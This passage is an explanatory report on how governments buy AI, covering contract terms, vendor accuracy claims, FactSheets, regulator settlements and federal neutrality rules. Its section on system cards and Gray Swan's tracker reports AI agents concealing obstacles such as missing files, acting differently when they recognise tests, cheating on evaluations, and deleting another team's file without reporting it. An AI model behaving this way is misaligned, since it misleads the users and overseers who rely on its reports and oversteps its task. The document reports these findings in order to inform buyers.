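The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, spoke to more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*. They described AI arriving through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features in existing tools. Kaye Sklar, who worked on the research, said in StateScoop's *How to buy AI for government* that "AI adoption and AI procurement are diverging". The interviewees' accounts lend some support to the seven-city study, although the published summary does not include how many people described each practice.

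The research also found that governments are shifting toward central buying, in which one IT agency negotiates licenses for the whole government. Central buying could solve the visibility problem in cities where each department buys its own software. But the agency often lets departments decide how to use the licenses, so a reviewer might approve a writing assistant that the benefits office later uses to summarize medical evidence. In its 2026 follow-up, *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, the Open Contracting Partnership adds that many of AI's risks appear only after a contract begins, and that technology and procurement staff typically work separately.

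The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) covers English councils' use of AI between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the councils using or exploring AI, 68% were buying it from outside suppliers or in the process of doing so. Among these, 61% said that understanding how AI is embedded in a product was a moderate or great barrier, and 58% said the same about knowing how to evaluate products. Both figures had fallen since the previous survey, which suggests that buyers are learning. However, only a third of councils replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

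In spring 2026 the Local Government Association surveyed 72 local government procurement professionals about purchasing in general. Of these, 88% wanted a library of performance measures and 83% wanted tools for modifying contracts. The response rate was 17%, but the results suggest that measuring and correcting a supplier's performance is difficult beyond AI purchases too.

None of these studies covers private companies, so they can't show whether corporate buyers ask about accuracy more often than public ones do. Companies do not have to follow public purchasing law, and a large one may have more bargaining power than a city. Published advice gives some idea of what companies are negotiating over. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists audit rights and incident notification among the clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for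 hallucinations among those still contested. ThoughtRiver sells contract software, so it is informed but has a commercial interest, and its list is not a survey of contracts.

### An order of work for buyers

A buyer can do most of the following before signing anything:

1. Bring together the procurement officer, the analyst who will monitor the system and someone who will use it. Agree on what the system is for, what counts as an error and who will check the results.
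2. Send every AI tool to a separate AI review, whatever it costs and however it arrives. This includes free tools, gifts, piggyback contracts and new features in existing software.
3. Put questions about accuracy in the RFP and give the answers points on the scorecard. Which cases did the provider test? Where does the system do worse? What will change after the sale?
4. Try the system on real cases before making a long commitment. Chile's digital agency built a test environment for checking providers' claims before full deployment, according to Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'*.
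5. Negotiate the terms that oversight will need. If the provider won't change its standard terms, list what is missing and decide whether the office can manage without it.
6. Give the signed contract to the person who will monitor the system, along with a list of events that should reopen the review. Allens (2025), an Australian law firm, suggests a change in how the organization uses the system, a performance problem or a test showing that the data has drifted.

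Three of the seven cities had set up the kind of AI review described in step 2. An employee who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened a ticket. Trained IT staff then assessed the risks. Some cities sorted tools by risk and approved the low-risk ones quickly. One city required further risk assessment, rules for use and regular monitoring for higher-risk tools. "It doesn't matter [to us] if it's free or not," a privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues.

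A separate review happens only if someone requests it. Hana's city therefore built the review into its online purchasing system, and she was fairly confident that it caught any AI bought through it. Staffing is also a problem, since most cities with privacy staff had only two to five people to review all their technology purchases. Departments that wanted a tool quickly sometimes treated the review as an obstacle, so a fast route for low-risk tools is worth having.

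Piggybacking can also be reasonable. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* recommends it as a way to get services quickly. Its advice on *Contract clauses* suggests a gap analysis for off-the-shelf products, which compares the provider's standard terms with the buyer's requirements. A city could do the same with a borrowed contract, keeping the price and adding whatever monitoring terms the provider will accept.

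### The terms that later oversight depends on

Cities can adapt these terms from existing templates. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies, offers a vendor agreement that requires providers to plan for incidents, fix them and let governments monitor and audit performance. It also has a FactSheet for providers to fill in, which *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines. Most of the seven cities planned to adopt only the items that mattered most to them. The European Commission's (2025) model clauses for public bodies buying high-risk AI define the system to include any new versions of it. Without that wording, a provider could argue that its promises applied only to the model it originally sold.

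| Contract term | What the deployer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Access to inputs, outputs and logs | Draw a random sample and trace an error to its cause |
| Permission to test and audit | Run a local evaluation without breaching the provider's terms |
| Regular performance data, including results by group | Compare the provider's figures with its own |
| Notice of model changes and new AI features, with a right to refuse them | Test again before relying on the new version |
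| Duty to report incidents by a deadline and fix them | Learn of failures that other customers found first |
| Responsibility for models supplied by other companies | Hold one company to account when the fault lies further up the chain |
| Payment tied to tested performance | Withhold money if the system does worse than promised |
| Data export and help with moving to another provider | Leave without losing its records |

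The permission to test should cover security as well as accuracy. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management tips* warns that a customer's security tests can set off the provider's alerts and interrupt the service unless both sides agree on them first. Responsibility for other companies' models matters because many providers build on a model they do not control, and the National Law Review notes that the developer's terms for that model may conflict with what the customer needs.

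A provider may refuse some of these terms. One interviewee said that companies were willing to walk away from a contract because they could easily sell to another city. The Open Contracting Partnership cautions that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even a strict contract does not rule out failure. An audit right is also of little use if nobody has time to exercise it. Johnson and colleagues did not compare how many failures cities caught with and without such terms, so the main argument for them is that an analyst can't check records the provider is free to withhold.

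### The benefits office's contract

Suppose the benefits office's contract covers price, uptime and data security, and has eight months left. The office was able to audit 200 cases because applications and results are in its own files. But it has no right to the system's logs, so the analyst can't tell whether a wrongful approval came from a misread payslip or a misapplied income limit. The provider could also replace the model next month without having to tell the office, whose 5% estimate might then no longer hold.

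The analyst should ask for the logs and for notice of changes now, while the provider hopes for a renewal. At renewal, the office could also make part of the price depend on a test, following the Open Contracting Partnership's (2026) advice to tie payments to tested functionality. For example, caseworkers could decide 400 randomly chosen applications, and the provider would receive the final payment only if the system got 13 or fewer wrong. A system with a true error rate of 2% would fail this test about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would pass about 6% of the time. The test would cost at least $2,400 in staff time.

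A provider that believes its own figure has little reason to refuse such a test. If it refuses, the office can at least ask whose applications the 98% figure is based on.

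## Reading what providers say about accuracy and failures

The procurement officer could email that question to the provider, or use the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a form that many American governments already send to AI companies. The form has 23 open-ended questions about a product, including how well the product performs and what data the company trained it on. Hundreds of companies and more than 300 public bodies use the form, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

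For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Blaine Kuehnert, Nari Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from AI companies and ten from public agencies.

### What 39 FactSheets contained

Two of the researchers scored each form separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, and settled disagreements by discussion. A 1 meant little or no relevant information, a 2 meant partial information and a 3 meant specifics. The scores measured how much a company disclosed, so a detailed but false answer could earn a 3.

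Companies did best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms scored 3 on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two scored only 1 on training data. One company wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. No form scored 3 on performance. Twenty-one forms included no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. None of the companies reported a test on a public dataset, so an agency could not rerun a test or compare two products on the same cases.

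Some companies answered the question about performance by citing time savings. One claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would want to know this, but staff could save that much time and still send out reports full of mistakes.

Being candid may even have put some companies at a disadvantage. The maker of one office chatbot reported that 79.5% of its answers were correct and to the point, against a target of 90%. Another company claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" for a similar product. A hurried buyer might well prefer the second product, even though the first company disclosed more.

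The 39 forms probably overstate how much AI companies in general disclose, because these companies chose to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure. Scoring the forms also took some judgment, since the scale was not designed for them.

### Why companies disclose so little

Many companies treat the form as advertising. One interviewee wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the company's product, and a public registry is a good place to do that. Some buyers encourage this. In an interview with Kuehnert and colleagues, a city finance specialist said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the AI would solve the problem.

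Companies also worry about who else will read their answers. Public records laws can require an agency to release what a company sends it, and one interviewee feared that the information "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would leave out the company's methods because "that's our edge".

Other companies don't know the answers, because a company that builds its product on another firm's model often has no access to the data behind it.

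These reasons explain the missing information on training data better than the missing information on performance. A company can test its finished product no matter who built the model inside it, and an error rate reveals little about how the product works. Some companies may not have run a proper test, and others may have disliked the result. The interviews can't show how often either was true.

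Kuehnert and colleagues want governments to keep the form, but they advise the coalition not to certify products based on it alone. They argue that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as evidence of quality. For example, one company wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an agency could then ask who does the reviewing and what they have caught. A privacy specialist described a company that willingly gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" with the specialist's agency. Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, suggests in TechBetter's *New research* that agencies judge a form by whether it gives them enough information to start that conversation.

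This is sensible advice for an agency with time to ask follow-up questions, but it relies on interviewees' accounts, and the researchers did not track whether later conversations produced the missing error rates. They had also volunteered with the coalition, which may have made them more hopeful about its form. An agency that follows their advice should get the important answers in writing, because an analyst can't hold a provider to something a salesperson said on a call.

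### What "90% response accuracy" leaves out

One of the 39 companies reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Most of them offered less than that, but a deployer would still need several more facts to estimate how many errors to expect.

The company does not say how many test questions it used or who had asked them. If the system got 45 out of 50 right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%, compared with 88% to 92% if it got 900 out of 1,000 right. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the test questions were easier than the deployer's. Developers may also have used the same questions to improve the system, in which case it would probably do worse on new ones.

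"Response accuracy" could mean several things. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, and it declines to answer 300 and gets 630 of the other 700 right. It has correctly answered 90% of the questions it attempted, but only 63% of all the questions. The company might also count an answer as accurate if it contains no false statement, even if it leaves out the fact the person needed.

A score also needs a baseline, meaning the result a simple alternative would achieve. If 90% of the people who apply to a benefits office qualify, a program that approves everyone will be 90% accurate, even though it approves every applicant who doesn't qualify. The staff's accuracy is another useful baseline, since a 90% accurate system would improve on staff who currently get 85% of decisions right.

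The company does not say which errors make up the other 10%, and some errors cost more than others. Say that a wrongful refusal costs the benefits office $375 and a wrongful approval costs it $125. (With three refusals for every seven approvals, as in its audit, that averages out at the $200 per error the office assumes.) Now compare two systems that each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Cost of errors |
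|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | $32,500 |
| System B | 20 | 80 | $17,500 |

Both are 90% accurate, but System A's errors cost almost twice as much.

Finally, the claim has no date or model version. If the company has replaced the model since the test, the 90% figure applies to a product it no longer sells.

### Launch posts and system cards

The largest AI developers publish far more about their models than the companies in the FactSheet study do, but some of it is marketing. In its 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported a score of 98% on a very hard mathematics test. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, whether from misuse or misalignment. It also monitored everything Astra and similar models did inside the company.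 The two accounts are compatible, since the best-aligned model on the market may still need close monitoring, but a manager who read only the launch post would probably budget for less monitoring.

Even precise scores can overstate how well a model will perform for a deployer. Fortune (2026) pointed out a disclaimer on the Astra blog post: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is the amount of computation the model spends on a task, so a deployer that chooses a lower-effort setting may get worse results than the published ones.

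Choosing the highest score also favors lucky results. If a company runs a 200-question test at five settings, and the true accuracy is 90% at each, the highest score will average about 92.5% if the five results are independent. Results on the same questions are usually correlated, which makes the gain smaller. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the Astra system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests. Without that explanation, a deployer can't correct for choices like these.

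Providers can also be candid about failures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI promises "a new standard for professional work" in one heading of the launch post and covers safety and alignment under another, so readers can't assume that sales material leaves out bad news.

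For a benefits office, this finding may be more useful than another accuracy score. Suppose an agent summarizes an applicant's file and doesn't mention that a payslip is missing. A caseworker who expects the agent to flag problems will accept the summary. A test that used only complete files would not reveal this failure. Once the office knows that the agent can miss absent documents, a caseworker can check the file against the list of required documents before reading the summary.

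OpenAI reported that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An office that uses the same model through another company's product should ask whether that product has similar instructions.

Even a candid provider's tests may not represent how a model behaves in actual use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will understate its failures at work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats on a difficult task can appear to have completed it, so a deployer should ask whether anyone read the test records or only collected the scores.

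### An outside check

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

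GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. These low rates are consistent with OpenAI's report of fewer improper actions, and they are stronger evidence than that report because OpenAI did not choose the scenarios. They don't establish whether the models tell users about obstacles, because an agent can hide a missing file from its user without cheating as Gray Swan measures it.

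The results also suggest that knowing a model's provider is a poor substitute for knowing its version. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. A deployer that knew only that its product "uses Gemini" could be wrong about the cheating rate by a factor of two or more.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means a benefits office can't see how closely the scenarios resemble its own work. Gray Swan has commercial interests too, and its December 2 change log mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating test. Meta develops competing models, so a careful reader would want to know what the credit was for. The tracker is still useful for narrowing a list of models before a local evaluation and for finding failures that a provider has not mentioned.

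### Who reads the documents

A published warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. More than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet to ask for information, but this does not show that anyone studies the answers. Coalition members have reported difficulty interpreting them. In interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues, both companies and agencies acknowledged that agency staff may lack the expertise to use detailed technical answers. Agencies often rely instead on certificates such as SOC 2, an audit standard for how a company manages customers' data. These certificates cover a company's general practices and do not show how often its product is wrong.

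System cards are even harder for a benefits office to use, because developers write them mainly for other readers. The GPT-6.2 card has long sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and the finding about missing files is easy to overlook among them. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards for a newsletter, skips much of the material that looks as expected.

Asking every caseworker to read a card would be unrealistic. The office could instead have its analyst check each new card for failures that could occur in benefits work, then give the caseworkers a short description and an example of each. The analyst would need to know which model the provider uses, and the provider may not have said.

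### Whether a stated figure changes what people do

People who never open a system card may still hear a model's headline accuracy figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested how such a figure affects people's trust. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their partners again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and measured how often participants switched to its prediction.

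Participants followed the model more when the stated accuracy was higher. The effect shrank after they saw how often the model was right. This is more direct evidence about belief than Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment, in which the systems differed in actual accuracy. But the participants were not experts, and a wrong guess about a date harms nobody. They also received feedback after a short series of predictions, while a caseworker may never learn that an approval was wrong. A stated figure would probably influence the caseworker for longer.

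An office that has checked some cases itself still has to decide how much the provider's figure should count. A simple method treats the claim as equivalent to some number of cases that the office has checked. If the provider claims an error rate of *c*, the office gives that claim the weight of *w* cases, and its own check finds *k* errors in *n* cases, then the combined estimate is

(w·c + k) / (w + n).

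(Statisticians will recognize the average of a beta distribution, a standard way to combine an earlier belief with new counts.)

The benefits office found 10 errors in 200 cases, and the provider claims an error rate of 2%. Full review pays for itself when the error rate is above 3%. If the office gives the provider's claim the weight of 50 cases, its estimate is (1 + 10)/250, or 4.4%, and it should review everything. If it gives the claim the weight of 500 cases, its estimate is (10 + 10)/700, or about 2.9%, and it should not pay for full review. The decision changes at a weight of 400 cases.

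A manager who trusts the provider enough could therefore see the audit, reason correctly and still leave the errors unchecked. A weight of 400 is hard to justify for an undated figure with no description of the cases, though an independent test on very similar applications might deserve that much.

### Figures that regulators challenged

Some claims are wrong by much more than three percentage points. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

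The mismatch between training and use is the part of the case most relevant to other deployers. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model was trained to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly gave it marketing text. A customer who asked which texts the 98% figure came from might have discovered the problem before buying.

The regulator's 53% figure also needs careful reading because the FTC described it in two ways, though it is far below 98% under either description. The press release describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, while the official notice describes it as accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. If the testers used only AI-written text, 53% is the share the tool recognized, and that alone doesn't show how often it mislabeled human writing. An FTC official compared the product to a coin toss, but a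 detector that recognized 53% of AI-written texts and never mislabeled human writing would be much more useful than a coin.

Workado settled, and the FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order in August 2025. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Under the terms that the FTC published for comment, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. Those terms last 20 years, with some exceptions. The order gives Workado's customers much more information than a voluntary form would, but it applies only to Workado.

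In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, but the investigation found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate".

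The office's announcement does not include a corrected rate, so the size of any exaggeration is unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and denied misrepresenting its hallucination rate. The agreement carries no financial penalty, according to the HIPAA Journal.

A buyer could have questioned the claim without any investigation, because rates this low are very hard to establish. If reviewers check *n* outputs and find no errors, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could use automated checks instead, but then the buyer would need to know how many errors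 those checks miss.

The claim also depends on what "per 100,000" refers to. If each summary contains 20 statements and the company counts statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one in every 5,000 summaries. The rate includes only severe errors, so a tool could make many lesser errors without affecting it.

The settlement addresses both gaps. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises such a figure during the next five years, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, suggests that businesses turn the settlement's prohibitions into questions to ask when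 they assess other AI products.

Two settlements can't show how common exaggerated claims are, because regulators pursue only a few companies and the allegations in both cases were never tested at trial. Both settlements also came after customers had bought the products, so a deployer that waits for a regulator to correct a figure may rely on it for years.

### Reading the benefits office's 98%

The benefits office can ask for the same details that Pieces now has to publish. Suppose its provider replies as follows:

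| Question | Provider's answer | What the office learns |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases did you test? | 1,500 online applications from two counties | The test included no paper applications, which make up 40% of the office's cases |
| What counted as an error? | A result that an experienced caseworker changed after reading the file | The definition matches the one in the office's audit |
| What would a simple rule have scored? | Nobody calculated it, but 80% of the applicants qualified | Approving everyone would have been 80% accurate, so the system adds something |
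| When was the test, and on which version? | 18 months ago, on the previous version | The figure may be out of date |
| How many errors were wrongful refusals? | The company did not record this | The office can't estimate what the errors would cost |
| Who ran the test? | The company's own staff | Nobody independent has confirmed the result |

The first answer suggests that the provider and the office could both be right. If the system gets 2% of online applications wrong and 9.5% of paper ones, its overall error rate in this office is 5%.

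The analyst can look for this pattern in the audit without checking any new cases. Suppose 80 of the 200 audited applications were on paper and the rest were online, and eight of the 10 errors were in the paper ones. The error rate would be 10% on paper and 1.7% online. If the type of application made no difference, at least eight of the 10 errors would be in paper applications only about 1% of the time. Ten errors are still too few to give precise rates, so the analyst should check more applications of each type before relying on these figures.

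If the 2% and 9.5% rates hold up, the office has a better option than reviewing everything. The table uses the same costs as before, $6 per check and $200 per undetected error, and again assumes that a check always finds the error.

| Cases reviewed each month | Cost of checking | Errors avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All 10,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
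| 4,000 on paper only | $24,000 | $76,000 | $52,000 |

Reviewing only the paper applications saves $12,000 a month more than reviewing everything, and the office considered this option only because it asked which cases the 98% came from. About 120 errors a month would remain among the online applications, so the analyst should keep checking a sample of those applications, especially after the provider changes the model.

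People who apply on paper may be older or poorer than those who apply online, and the provider has not broken down its results by group.

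## Checking beliefs about bias and political neutrality

The director may believe that software is neutral and treats everyone the same, and so not worry about the missing breakdown. But "neutral" can mean either free of group bias or politically neutral, and these are separate beliefs about software.

Evidence that a system treats groups equally is not evidence that it is politically neutral, or the reverse. The eligibility system only marks applications as eligible or ineligible, so it can't take a political side, but it could misjudge applications in Spanish twice as often as those in English. A political test wouldn't detect this because it compares answers to opposing requests. Suppose the office also has a chatbot that drafts letters. It could make equally few mistakes for every group and still write a stronger letter for raising benefits than for cutting them. Group-bias tests compare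 error rates on cases with a known right answer, so they wouldn't detect the difference between the letters.

Governments also mix ideological bias with unequal treatment of groups. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns ideological bias. But one of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements and complied for other races, which is unequal treatment whatever ideology lay behind it (Federal Register, 2025).

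A belief audit should therefore cover each kind of neutrality separately. Auditors could ask how many results are wrong out of 100 applications in English, and out of 100 in other languages. They could also ask whether the chatbot would write equally good letters for and against benefit cuts.

### The idea that a machine is impartial

The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar uses the term *machine heuristic* for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. The rule is partly right, since software doesn't hold grudges or get tired. But a system that applies the same learned rule to everyone can still be wrong more often about groups that were rare in its training data.

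In *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021), Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli tested how this idea affects reactions to unequal outcomes. When a decision produced gender or racial disparities, participants were less likely to see bias if an algorithm had made it than if a person had, because they thought the algorithm applied its rules without regard to who someone was. They were also less willing to act against the possible discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found a similar effect in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. One sample consisted of tech workers, so the effect is not confined to people who know little about software.

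In Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), participants judged algorithms about as fair as human managers at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. But someone who dislikes the idea of an algorithm choosing staff may still be slow to suspect prejudice when its choices favor one group.

In all three works, people reacted to descriptions of decisions and did not supervise a system. The experiments are good evidence that believing a system is impartial makes people less suspicious. It is reasonable to infer that this belief also makes deployers check fewer outputs, but the experiments did not measure that.

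Interviews suggest other reasons for weak scrutiny. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 industry practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Some teams learned of serious problems only from customers' complaints, and many had no data on their users' demographics. Without that data, a team can't compare groups even if it suspects a gap. People who agree to an interview about fairness are probably more alert to it than their colleagues are.

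The evidence about buyers is more indirect. The city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study seldom raised inaccuracy as a risk, and in a survey by Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), fewer than half of the US hospitals using predictive models had tested them locally for bias. Neither finding shows that these buyers thought AI was impartial.

### What US federal contracts require

Federal agencies must now include neutrality requirements in their contracts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. The rules don't apply to a city benefits office, but it may buy the same models. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested in NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* that developers may not want to maintain one system for the government and another for everyone else.

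The executive order set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means the model is nonpartisan and its developer does not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, turned these principles into purchasing rules in Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every solicitation for an LLM after December 11, 2025, must include contract terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, which must include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires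 after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

An agency must request at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a channel for feedback about outputs. It may also request items such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers) and the results of bias tests. Vought gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of a bias test and adds that some purchases will need benchmarks in several languages. The language benchmarks would be more useful than the prompt pairs to an agency that handles benefits. But the extra requests are optional, so an agency could comply without seeing any bias test results.

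The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memorandum in an acquisition letter of the same title on May 8. Its contract clause prohibits a system from favoring or disfavoring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Contractors must confirm every year that they still comply. If a contractor fails to fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in performance evaluations or end the contract. The letter does not cover management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories.

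The clause requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and supply summary results on request. Combining results for different kinds of bias can hide a serious problem. Suppose a contractor runs 500 political prompt pairs and 20 demographic tests, and every political pair passes but half of the demographic tests fail. The contractor can truthfully report that 98% of its bias tests passed. The letter separately requires an assessment of civil rights implications and bias testing before deployment, so officials have good reason to ask for separate results for each kind of bias.

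The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, took longer to settle its wording. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The law firm Venable (2026) noted that GSA removed this reference in June but still defined the principles at length. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which dropped most of them.

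| | March draft | June draft | Final clause, effective October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to meet both principles | Meet both principles | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Neutrality | No favoring of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favoring of "ideological dogmas" | The list of principles is gone |
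| Government tests | Its own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Its own benchmarks, disclosed only if it penalizes a contractor over bias | Tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs up to a cap | No more than 25% of the affected order |

The final clause also gives contractors seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. An agency should agree with the contractor on which kind of bias this covers.

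GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause covers products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide contracts on November 6 and follow with formal rulemaking.

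The budget office's memorandum still requires contract terms on both principles. An Energy Department contract may therefore explicitly require political neutrality, while GSA's clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to be accurate and, on request, to provide documents about how they test for bias.

### The dispute over the rules

The government's case starts with accuracy. One of the executive order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because, according to the order, its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. An agency that relies on a model for facts has good reason to want to know about such choices, which it can't easily discover itself. Joel Thayer, who works on AI policy at the conservative America First Policy Institute, defended the draft to NOTUS as "just laying out the ground rules ahead of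 time". He did not believe contractors were confused about what the terms meant, though he agreed that enforcement needed more work.

Many contractors disagreed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the June draft. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the principles infeasible because language models are probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that a model will always be accurate. This objection is sound against the absolute duty in that draft, but weaker against a duty to make reasonable efforts or a contract that sets a maximum error rate.

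On August 3, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles. EPIC (2026) explains that terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" came with no explanation of how developers should measure them. The government would also choose its own benchmarks, so an administration could threaten termination to push developers toward its politics.

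That fear is easier to understand after Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and in February ordered agencies to stop using it. The dispute was over contract terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not slanted answers, but it shows that a president may describe such a disagreement as ideological.

The final clause addressed some of these objections. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed tests for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her complaint seems fair, because contractors can't prepare for a test of something undefined. BSA, the software trade group, had asked the government to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. Widely available tests would be easier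 to contest, but developers could also train their models on them. Publishing the definitions and scoring rules while keeping the questions private would address both concerns.

Civil rights groups raised a different objection, about group bias. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) argues that a system designed to ignore protected characteristics is not neutral where the law requires people to consider them. The groups wanted contractors to show instead that their deployed systems comply with civil rights law. One practical reason to agree with part of the objection is that if the benefits office deleted each applicant's language from its records, the system might still misread Spanish payslips, and the analyst could not find out.

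### Paired prompts

A tester can measure political neutrality by giving a model two requests that differ only in their political side and comparing the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other fails on that pair.

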